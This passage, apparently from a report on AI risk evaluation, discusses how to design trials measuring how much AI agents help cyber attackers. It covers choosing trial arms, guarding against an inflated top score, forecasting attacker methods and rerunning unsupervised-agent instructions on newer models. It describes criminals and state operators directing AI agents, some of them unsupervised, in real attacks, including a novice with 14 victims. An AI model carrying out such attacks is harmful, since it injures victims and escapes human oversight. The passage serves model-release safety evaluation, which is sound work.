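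Researchers shouldn't just report the highest-scoring arm, because chance inflates the top score. Suppose four AI arms of 100 people each all have a true success rate of 40%. Each arm's measured rate has a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points, so the highest of the four would average about 45%. Researchers can avoid this exaggeration by choosing the most promising arm in a pilot and then testing it on new participants.

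Researchers also risk testing a method that is available in theory but that nobody in the group would find. If participants in a free-choice arm did far worse than those in the best fixed condition, many attackers would probably also fail to get the most out of AI, at least for now.

A trial could be based on the method attackers are expected to use when its results are applied, because safety decisions outlast the trials behind them and attackers' methods can spread quickly. Anthropic reports that by September 2026, the operating model it documented in November 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. A trial that took the methods of autumn 2025 as its standard and published its results a year later would have described how criminals used to work. Ordinary users' shift towards automatic approval also supports using expected methods rather than current ones.

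Researchers have to guess how attackers will use AI, and they can use a guess to justify almost any trial arm. Someone who wants an alarming result can predict that all attackers will soon run agents unsupervised, and someone who wants a reassuring result can predict better safeguards. Recording the forecast and its evidence before the trial makes it harder to choose a forecast to suit the result, though the forecast may still be wrong.

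An unsupervised arm is the easiest to keep up to date. Researchers can save each participant's launch instruction and run it again with a newer model on a clean range, without recruiting anyone. They can't do this with goal-level direction, because people would have responded differently to a different agent. The saved instructions will become outdated as attackers learn to write better ones, but the reruns would still show how much the model alone changed the result.

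| Method to match | AI arms to include | How to prepare participants |
|---|---|---|
| Typical today | Chat-only advice; a coding agent that can't reach the range | Ordinary experience, little training |
| Most effective within reach | Goal-level direction; unsupervised run; free choice if numbers allow | Practice with a good public harness |
| Expected when results are used | Goal-level direction; unsupervised run, repeated with later models | Practice based on a forecast written in advance |

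For decisions about releasing a model, the strongest case is for testing the most effective method within an attacker's reach. An attacker only needs to find that method, and the novice with 14 victims shows that finding it can take very little skill. The best arms still depend on the attacker. Goal-level direction is the closest match for novices and most of the documented criminals. A trial about criminals should also include an unsupervised run, since some criminals already use one. For state operators, researchers would do better to recruit experts and have the agent stop only before consequential actions. Hardly anyone would choose this condition from the four standard definitions, but it matches the best-documented state campaign.
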